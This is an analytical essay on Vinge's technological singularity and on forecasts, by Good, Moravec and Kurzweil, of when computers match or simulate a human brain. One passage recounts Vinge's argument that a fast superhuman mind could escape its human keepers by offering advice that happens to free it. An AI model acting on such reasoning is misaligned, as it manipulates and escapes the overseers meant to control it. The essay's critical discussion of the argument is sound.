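# Vernor Vinge's technological singularity and the question of when computers could simulate a human brain

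## Background: the idea of a singularity and the measurement of brains and computers

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which technology produces superhuman intelligence and human models of the future stop working. Vernor Vinge made the term widely known in this sense with his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Superhuman intelligence is greater than any human's and could exist in a machine, a computer network, an enhanced person or some combination of these. Forecasters often try to date the event by estimating how much computing a human brain does, then using the growth of computer hardware to work out when a machine will do as much.

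Such forecasts easily confuse a machine that can do what people do, by whatever means, with a working simulation of a human brain. A machine might match people at every task without containing anything like a brain, and a simulated brain might run too slowly or too crudely to match people at any task.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of electronic computing who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at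 zero. Near an essential singularity, the function neither settles towards a value nor grows steadily.

Ulam paraphrases the remark in one sentence, gives no date for it, and doesn't mention thinking machines. It isn't clear whether he or von Neumann supplied the word "singularity." Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect, and that seems right. The memoir also shows that von Neumann's predictions were not always correct. Ulam credited him with very good guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, but after the war von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and it did not come.

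I. J. Good was a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any person and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could then design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a paper Good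 wrote in 1959, and notes that Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers.

The first step of the argument is fairly strong. If the machine is the best that human designers could build, a better designer should be able to build a better one. The later steps are weaker, because the argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If the first improvement were one unit and each later one were half the size of the one before, improvements could continue forever without adding up to more than two units. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't justify that certainty.

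Good also reported an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would not be worth its cost, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the money. He gave no calculation to support this estimate, which matters because it implies that a machine far more intelligent than any person would soon follow one equal to a person.

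Good judged it "more probable than not" that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century, but none was. He presented this as opinion, though he also did some arithmetic. He put the human cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, at about five billion nerve cells. At ten dollars for each artificial cell, he estimated that a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of all the nerve cells of a brain, and even of a whole man. He expected computers to have perhaps a million times the brain's pulse rate, but the brain does vastly more things at once, so he concluded that the machine would probably have to do an enormous number of operations in parallel. He added that nerve cells are unreliable and the brain presumably spends much of its activity on redundancy, so a computer with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain.

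### Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

Later writers based their predicted dates on measured trends in hardware. Vinge was a science-fiction novelist who also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*. His 1993 essay combined Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence with a claim about the limits of human prediction.

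Hans Moravec is a roboticist who spent his career at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he writes that his work on robot vision in the early 1970s persuaded him that the computers of the time were far too weak even for vision, let alone for everything a nervous system does.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, argued in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He uses "singularity" in his own sense and expects it in 2045.

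### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron, or nerve cell, sends signals as spikes, brief electrical pulses that run along a fibre to the synapses, the connections through which one neuron acts on another. In the standard simplified account, given by Good (1959), some synapses stimulate the receiving neuron and others inhibit it. The neuron fires if, over a suitable short period, the stimulations outnumber the inhibitions by more than some threshold. It fires fully or not at all, and cannot fire again for about a thousandth of a second. Good conceded that real neurons are slightly more complicated, but many computer models keep little more than this rule. They treat the neuron as a point without shape that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Neuroscientists call such a model a point neuron.

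The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, but it is recent and less certain than its fame suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, recounts that published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, before 100 billion became the accepted number around 1991 without any clear study behind it. The figure of 86 billion dates from 2009, when researchers used a new counting technique on the brains of four men. Goriely reconstructed the four values, which range from about 79 to 95 billion, and calculated that so small a sample supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women, which gives an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a clear explanation for why the two ranges barely touch.

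Roberto Lent, whose group made the second count, defends the familiar figure against this criticism in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The disagreement matters little for estimating when computers could simulate a human brain, since the highest and lowest counts differ by less than a factor of two.

Synapses are harder to count than neurons, and they matter more, because estimates of the brain's computing power often assign an amount of computation to each synapse. Researchers estimate the total by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives about 16 billion neurons for the cerebral cortex, some three times Good's figure, and *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health* cites an estimate of roughly 7,000 synapses for each neuron there. The product is about 110 trillion synapses,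 or 1.1 × 10^14. In this notation, 10^9 is a billion, 10^12 is a trillion, and each increase of one in the exponent, called an order of magnitude, multiplies the number by ten.

*On human nanoscale synaptome* halves this product, on the grounds that every synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Halving is correct if the average number of synapses per neuron includes both those a neuron receives and those it makes on others, but wrong if it includes only those it receives. The range commonly given for the whole brain, 10^14 to 10^15, is much wider than this factor of two. However, the separate figures for cortex and cerebellum in *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health* add up to between 1 and 2 × 10^14, so the lower end of the range has better support.

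### Operations per second and the growth of hardware

Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 of these per second and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. Moravec used an older measure, MIPS, or million instructions per second. An instruction is any basic step a processor carries out, such as doing arithmetic, comparing two numbers, or fetching a number from memory. There is no exact conversion between the two measures. If one instruction is treated as roughly one floating point operation, 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions per second, is about 10^14 FLOP/s, though this estimate can easily be off by several times.

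A computer's speed also depends on the task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put Deep Blue's speed on any other task at only 1,000 MIPS.

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The best-known case is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to about two years. Forecasters are interested instead in price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, which was growing before chips existed. Moravec plotted it for machines built since 1900, including mechanical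 calculators. He found a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, a doubling about every four years, and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, a doubling about every two. He estimated that the doubling time shrank to 18 months in the 1980s and to a year in the late 1990s.

Small differences in doubling time make a large difference to when computers reach a given speed. A personal computer of 1997 ran at somewhat over 100 MIPS. Twenty doublings multiply speed by about a million, which would bring its successors to 100 million MIPS. They would reach that speed in 2017 if each doubling takes one year, in 2027 if it takes 18 months, and in 2037 if it takes two years.

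Neither Moore's law nor the longer curve is a law of nature, and engineers have often predicted the end of both. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching three thousandths of a millimetre, experienced people published many articles explaining why the shrinking had to stop. Instead, it sped up. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting an end too early, but it does not prove that engineers will overcome the next obstacle.

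### The four parts of a dated forecast

Every dated forecast in this subject has four parts, stated or implied: a target, an estimate of what the target requires, a trend that would meet that requirement, and the further conditions that the trend would not meet. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom followed much the same plan to make a case for superhuman artificial intelligence by about 2033. He started with estimates of the brain's processing power, then considered when hardware would match it and how to create the software.

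Moravec forecast when computers would reach hardware parity, the point at which a computer can do as many useful operations per second as a human brain, regardless of what software exists. The largest supercomputers of 1998 already did a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass the brain within a decade. But he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, so he asked when such power would cost about $1,000. His answer was the 2020s, well over ten years later than if he had ignored price.

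Hans Moravec estimated the requirement at 100 million MIPS by scaling up from the retina of the eye. Spread over 100 billion neurons, that allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he said was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. He was assuming efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His estimate, and the date he derived from it, therefore do not apply to a neuron-by-neuron simulation of the brain.

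Growth in the computing power on the market also may not reach the people who would use it. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes how the computers used in artificial intelligence research stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became steadily cheaper, but researchers' budgets fell just as fast, from ten-million-dollar machines in the 1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s.

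The other conditions, besides faster chips, are programs, data for the programs to learn from, and knowledge of how the brain works, which a simulation needs most. Moravec expected programs to keep pace with hardware. He pointed out that programs that read print began to appear when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and that versions that could learn unusual typefaces from examples came once computers passed 100 MIPS. His examples suggest that weak hardware had been holding researchers back, but they are all successes, so they cannot show which abilities will still be missing when the hardware is ample. Moravec's doctoral adviser, the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy, held nearly the opposite view. According to Moravec, McCarthy believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs,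 whose timing cannot be predicted from hardware trends.

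## Vinge's argument: superhuman intelligence and the limit of prediction

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. Its claims about superhuman intelligence and about the limits of prediction need separate support. Vinge doesn't number his steps, but the reasoning comes down to four:

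1. Computer hardware has improved along a steady curve for decades and will keep improving.
2. Better technology will open at least one of four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that a person and a machine amount to one superhuman intelligence, or biological improvement of the human intellect.
3. Superhuman intelligence will then drive technical progress, which will become much faster and will include building still more intelligent successors at shorter and shorter intervals.
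4. The models people use to think about the future will stop working, because they come from a world in which nothing was more intelligent than a person.

For the first step, Vinge relied on the hardware curve in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. The second step is harder to defend, since a fast computer is not necessarily an intelligent one. Vinge answered that science could reach superhuman intelligence in several ways, which he took as another reason for confidence. He was only partly right, because having four routes improves the odds if they can fail independently, but by his own account the first three depend largely on hardware, and all three also need software that nobody had written. The fourth, biological improvement, could continue even if computers stalled, but then a trend in computer hardware can't be used to predict when it would succeed.

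Vinge supported the third step with an analogy. Natural selection tests changes through the survival or death of real animals, so adaptation takes generations. People can test ideas in their heads, which Vinge thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such tests even faster would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals. The analogy makes a large acceleration plausible but doesn't give a rate. Max More, a philosopher who commented on the essay in 1998, objected that even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

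Vinge's forecast rests on a guess about politics as well as hardware, because he also assumed that nobody would stop the process. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so he thought that a law against it would merely ensure that someone else got there first.

In the abstract, Vinge predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023, and that the human era will end shortly after. He is more careful in the body of the essay, where he gives calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had already been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability for this range, which ends seven years after the abstract's date. Vinge (2010) told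 a conference on artificial intelligence that he still held to the same schedule.

### Beyond hardware parity, and around it

Vinge treated hardware parity with the brain as a rough minimum for a machine mind. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts and experiments, so self-aware machines would probably come only once hardware was "substantially more powerful" than the brain. This is sensible, because researchers with computing power to spare can use inefficient programs and run many that fail. But he never said how much more power they would need, and the date depends on that. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a machine with ten times the brain's power comes about five years after parity, and one with a hundred times comes about ten years after.

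Vinge allowed one exception, which was that someone might build a mind equal to a person's on weaker hardware if they accepted that it would think slowly. He had used this idea in his 1981 story *True Names*. With a hundredth of the necessary computing power, such a mind would take a hundred seconds to do what a person's mind does in one. Vinge called this far-fetched because researchers would have to get the software right while waiting a very long time for each result.

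Vinge thought that improving people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, might be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a mind from nothing. Evolution already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain, so an engineer who adds to the brain doesn't first have to work out what a mind is. Vinge proposed mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving it, and better use of the internet. He said the internet was advancing fastest of these and might bring on the technological singularity before anything else did.

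Direct links to the brain looked harder. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from menus, and that a crude connection might be enough because the brain can learn to use it. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a vast web of electrodes precisely, and scientists would have to know the fine structure of the visual system. Adding a new channel to those the brain already has would be far harder still.

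It is also hard to tell when amplification has succeeded. Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that is enough, superhuman intelligence had arrived by 1993. Damien Sullivan made a similar point in the email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Companies already build things, such as the Boeing 747, that reportedly no single person fully understands, so he argued that in terms of superhuman accomplishments the singularity has already happened. Vinge recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 conference who thought this version had happened centuries ago. It is therefore much less clear when networks or human-machine teams would meet the forecast than when a single machine would.

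### Faster minds and different minds

Weak superhumanity, one of Vinge's two kinds of superhuman intelligence, is a humanlike mind that runs faster. He introduced it to argue that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. Suppose you are confined to a house, with little access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than you. A year of your thinking takes about 32 seconds of their time. Over some years of your time, you could surely come up with helpful advice that would happen to set you free. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at the same ratio is tens of thousands of years of thought.

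Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, and Vinge admitted that it's hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed. A thousand years of dog life would probably not produce a single human insight, though he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem.

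The distinction matters for forecasts that start from the brain. Whole brain emulation is a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces its inner workings. If it succeeded, it would presumably produce a humanlike mind, which faster hardware would then speed up. In the 1998 debate, Vinge said that uploading, which means transferring a person's mind to such a model, avoids most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible. But he said that in its most conservative form, uploading gives only weak superhumanity.

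This leaves a gap in the 1993 argument. The hardware trend that Vinge used for his dates leads most directly to faster minds, but he thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity come from considering different kinds of mind. Faster minds might design these. Human researchers already have human-level intelligence and have not yet made themselves much smarter, so More doubted that this would happen quickly. Vinge's example of the dog shows that he didn't think speed was enough, but it doesn't settle whether faster human minds could design different kinds, because a person, unlike a dog, can study their own brain.

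### How the singularity might fail to happen

Vinge set out conditions under which he would be wrong. He took some of them from a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that a mind could exist in something other than living tissue. They disagreed about how much raw computing a brain does, and so about how far behind the computers of 1992 were. The table gives the three views. The dates for the two minority views come from simple arithmetic, assuming that computing power doubles every 18 months.

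| Participants | View of the hardware in 1992 | When computers would reach parity |
|---|---|---|
| A minority | The largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain | By about 2007 |
| The majority | Parity was ten to forty years away, as Moravec had estimated | 2002 to 2032 |
| Another minority | Computers might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short | As late as about 2042 |

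The second minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. The majority's range for hardware parity is close to Vinge's own window of 2005 to 2030 for machine minds. But if machine minds need hardware well above parity, then parity in the late 2020s or early 2030s would probably bring them after 2030, so Vinge's window fits only the earlier part of the majority's range. The workshop is also thin evidence, because Vinge cites it as a personal communication from Kurt Thearling and doesn't say how many people held each view.

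If the second minority was right, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". He said the same of two well-known arguments against machine minds, by the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. But steady growth would close a gap of ten orders of magnitude in about fifty years, so Vinge's conclusion needs a further premise, that hardware cannot keep improving on its own. Each generation of chips is more complex to design than the last, so engineers have to automate more and more of the work. If they could not, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

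In that case people would have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. Vinge imagined that commercial signal processing would be superb, but that no machine would ever wake up. He thought people would probably see the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

This premise is awkward for the main argument. In the first two steps, growing hardware makes intelligent machines possible, while here increasingly capable machines keep the hardware growing. Both can be true, and together they would make a strong feedback loop. But the first step needs steady hardware growth that doesn't depend on increasingly capable machines, and under this premise it does depend on them.

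In later talks, Vinge put more of the blame for a possible failure on software. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) jokingly proposed "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. A millionfold improvement in hardware would then do only twice as much for software as a thousandfold improvement. He also listed signs of the opposite, such as programmers borrowing methods from biology and treating programming as training, teaching or evolution.

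Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described the failure in more detail for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. In his scenario, large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop wanting better hardware because nobody can use it properly, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law ends, even though physics may still allow improvement, and research into new materials also stagnates, partly for lack of better computers. Simple, regular components such as data storage keep improving longest. Vinge called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wondering what had happened to the singularity.

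He then sketched three scenarios that might follow. The first was a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, and the second was a long golden age with a smaller and richer population. The third was a repeating cycle of disaster and recovery, which he found much more plausible than the golden age. The talk was an exercise in considering alternatives, and he added a note telling anyone who found it out of context that he still regarded the technological singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

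That phrase, or a close variant, appears in Vinge's talks of 2005, 2007 and 2010. It is a weaker claim than it seems, because it excludes every future in which a catastrophe comes first and gives no probability for the rest. In September 1998, Vinge ranked his scenarios, though he remarked that betting was foolish. He put "no Singularity" second because he reasoned that people might never learn to manage complex software.

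### From *Omni* to *IEEE Spectrum*

Vinge had been making the argument for a decade before the NASA symposium. The Long Now Foundation (2004) says that he first published the idea in novels and a lecture in the early 1980s, while in his own talks he traced it to "First Word", a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. The limit on prediction reflects a difficulty he saw in writing science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology may do, and in the 1993 essay he described how they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set unimaginable things millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now put the unknowable in the near future.

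Vinge's central event stayed the same over the years, but his list of routes to it changed. By 1998 he had added fine-grained distributed systems, in which huge numbers of small computers spread through everyday objects and work together. He ranked this route first, with a very fast transition. In 2010 he called it Digital Gaia and listed it beside artificial intelligence, intelligence amplification, and networks combined with humanity. The list no longer included purely biological improvement, one of the original four routes. He said that biological life has its virtues but "doesn't have legs" in this context.

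He also came to distinguish the singularity itself from how fast it would happen. In a hard takeoff the transition takes a few hours or days, and in a soft takeoff it takes years. He hoped for a soft takeoff, which would give people time to plan, but he thought a hard one quite possible. Vinge (2008) returned to the subject in *Signs of the singularity*, part of a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he gives two reasons to take a hard takeoff seriously. One is the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. The other is the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

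Neither ground is very strong. The Slammer worm shows how fast a finished program can copy itself, not how fast a program can design a better one. The rise of humans was sudden only compared with evolution. Two years later Vinge preferred another precedent, the Cambrian explosion of about half a billion years ago, when a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years. He thought the coming era might bring as much variety in decades. This precedent suggests many kinds of mind appearing together, rather than one pulling ahead as humans did.

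### Is the future beyond it really unpredictable?

Vinge made his strongest statement about prediction in a 1995 *Wired* interview, quoted by Elon University. He called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the idea wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on it, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen people commented and Vinge replied. In September 1998, an open debate ran for two weeks on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Vinge was used to people doubting that a machine could ever equal a person, but these critics more often doubted that such a machine's successors would be unknowable.

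Vinge liked to say that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, not because we are so far above them. He pointed out that people have general theories of language, logic and computation that apply to minds very unlike their own. Vinge conceded that he had only an intuition against this, not a decisive argument. He had also come to find a milder picture more plausible, in which a superhuman mind looks fairly human at the top level but draws on an immense amount of work below it, as a person draws on intuition.

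Hanson's argument shows that people might understand such a mind in general terms, but not that they could predict what it would do next. A chess player can know a strong program's goal and still be unable to predict its next move. Speed alone could also prevent prediction, since someone who needs a year to follow an hour of the mind's reasoning cannot use it to forecast the next hour. Sullivan, who thought that, given enough time, any human could understand any thinking being, accepted that much faster minds might overwhelm people in practice.

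In the same debate, the programmer Hal Finney argued that people might predict some simple facts about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts. He pointed out that even insects deal with people fairly well. Butterflies avoid human collectors because they avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches have thrived around people. Their built-in "model" of a person leaves out nearly everything, but it is right about the few things that matter to them. This is a good reply to the claim that superhuman minds would be "completely unknowable", but it is less comforting than it looks, because natural selection shaped the butterfly's caution over a great many generations. People would be meeting superhuman minds for the first time, and they couldn't know in advance which of their simple rules would hold.

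The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what "unpredictable" means. An election is uncertain, but a forecaster can still give one candidate much better odds, so prediction is a matter of degree. Forecasters can also rule things out. If nothing can send a signal faster than light, a superhuman mind cannot either, and no computer of a practical size will be able to solve certain mathematical problems. Vinge granted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable.

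Bostrom's objection matters most in practice. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it turn out well, because no action has a foreseeable result. He thought forecasters could know something, because people will create the first superhuman minds and can influence what those minds value. A mind with enough power will tend to make the world fit its values, so a forecaster might be able to narrow the future down to a few broad possibilities. This assumes that the designers succeed in giving the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom acknowledged that they might fail.

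Vinge's own essay supports Bostrom here. Vinge compares the singularity to an avalanche that small things can trigger, and says that people are free to set the initial conditions so that events go less badly. That advice makes sense only if people can foresee that some conditions lead to better results than others, though Vinge warns that the right nudge might not be clear.

During the debate, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is a much weaker claim than "completely unknowable", and most of the objections no longer apply to it. Hanson (1998) said in *Singularity* that it was hard to object much to the new wording. But Vinge returned to stronger language in 2007, when he told the Long Now Foundation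 that events after the singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", and that this made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition.

Some participants objected to the word "singularity". Michael Lorrey suggested that the singularity is more like a horizon. As people become more intelligent they can see further, so the incomprehensible part of the future recedes and nobody ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see it that way. But he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and he wasn't sure that someone who went through it would still be the same person. An embryo grows into a child, he said, yet it seems wrong to describe the child as an embryo that has moved its horizon. He also regretted that the word suggests something becoming infinite, which he had never meant.

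With the claim about prediction softened, Hanson now considered timing the central issue. Most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might appear and transform the world sometime in the next billion years. Vinge expected them within decades, and a transformation within a few years after that. Hanson took the argument for such speed to be that progress goes faster when the processors doing the thinking go faster. He objected that progress sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although human brains ran no faster. During the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster but progress did not speed up much.

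Finney answered that computers might matter only above some threshold, and that in 1998 they still supplied too small a share of the world's thinking to show an effect. This is a fair reply to Hanson's second fact, but it also means that hardware growth up to 1998 could not confirm Vinge's third step. Hanson replied that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at the same rate, the economy might double about every two years. That would be extraordinary growth, but he wasn't sure it would be fast enough for what Vinge described.

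Vinge responded with his ranked list of scenarios and did not defend a rate. Hanson then gave up and concluded that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that big changes will come when superhuman intelligence does. He considered Vinge's views on how soon and how fast this would happen to be opinions separate from the concept.

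## Kurzweil's argument: accelerating returns and the year 2045

Vinge never said how fast progress would go, but Ray Kurzweil gives a rate, writes equations for it and derives dates from them. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produces more capable methods that help produce the next stage, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, so the rate of exponential growth also rises.

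The law applies to whole fields such as computing, not to any single approach within them. Kurzweil calls each approach a paradigm and expects it to follow an S-curve: growth is slow, then fast, then levels off as the approach runs out of potential. Shrinking the transistors on a chip is one paradigm. When it is exhausted, another takes over and the field's exponential growth continues.

His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century that shows how many calculations per second $1,000 bought. The machines used five successive paradigms, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. The speed that $1,000 bought doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits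 to take over.

The plot resembles Moravec's, but Kurzweil drew much broader conclusions from it. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A doubling every ten years gives only about 15,000, though he also expected the doublings to speed up. A bigger problem is that nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress" as they can measure how many calculations per second a dollar buys.

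### The equations

Kurzweil's fullest derivation is *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. It uses V for the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t for time. The c's are constants. The first version has two assumptions:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
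2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time, like Moore's law.

Kurzweil then adds spending on computation, N, which he assumes also grows exponentially, with N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to spending times computing power, so dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], where exp(x) means e^x. This is double exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

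The double exponential comes entirely from the assumption about spending, which the model doesn't explain. If spending levelled off, growth would return to an ordinary exponential. Even exponential growth requires knowledge to grow at a rate strictly proportional to computing power. If discoveries get harder, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of existing knowledge, then W grows as the square of time and each doubling takes longer than the last. Kurzweil considers his first assumption conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects, as when a better circuit runs a better algorithm. That is a good reason to expect large returns from knowledge, but it doesn't show that new knowledge stays equally easy to find.

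Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the historical data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

This gives about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion per second in 2000. For 2000 and later, he assumed circuits specialised for neural-network calculations, at a hundredth of the usual cost or less. He estimated that this assumption saved about six years in 2001 and less later in the century. By his formula, dropping it would delay a projected date in the early 2020s by nearly six years and one in the 2040s by four or five.

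Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. From that figure, he projected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain in about 2023, one cent would buy the same in about 2037, and $1,000 would buy the computing power of ten billion brains in about 2049.

### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's 2023 date is for when $1,000 would buy hardware as powerful as a human brain, and he has always said that hardware is not enough. He expected much of the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which means working out the principles by which its several hundred regions process information. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) thought researchers would do this within about twenty years.

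His first milestone is therefore a few years after hardware parity. He expects artificial intelligence to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), and he has publicly bet that a machine will pass for human in conversation by then. He is forecasting performance parity, the point at which a machine does a stated set of tasks as well as people do, whatever its inner workings, so the forecast doesn't require a simulated brain. According to the 2005 appendix, a model that includes every neuron and connection would need a thousand times more computing power, which $1,000 would buy in about 2031 under the formula.

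The second milestone is 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity as he defines it. In a Q&A published for *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, shows that he was comparing the computing capacity people produce in one year with that of all human intelligence. He did not date the singularity to the early 2030s because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough.

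The appendix contains enough figures to check this. It puts annual spending on computation at about a trillion dollars and all human intelligence at 10^26 calculations per second. At that level of spending, a year's production of computing would equal all human intelligence in about 2026 and exceed it a thousandfold in about 2034, a millionfold in about 2042 and a billionfold in about 2049. Reaching a billionfold by 2045 would take about $41 trillion a year. Kurzweil expected spending to rise, so the four-year gap isn't a serious error. But the choice of a billion doesn't come from the formula, and someone who thought a thousandfold was profound enough would put Kurzweil's singularity in the 2030s.

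Kurzweil has kept both dates but changed how much he expects intelligence to increase. According to the publisher's summary of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), artificial intelligence will exceed human levels by the end of the decade, and by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to it and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". He repeated the forecast in an interview with *The Guardian*, as reported in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. If ten billion people each gained a millionfold, the total would be a thousandth of what he described in 2005. By his formula, that lower total should arrive about seven years sooner.

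### A different singularity from Vinge's

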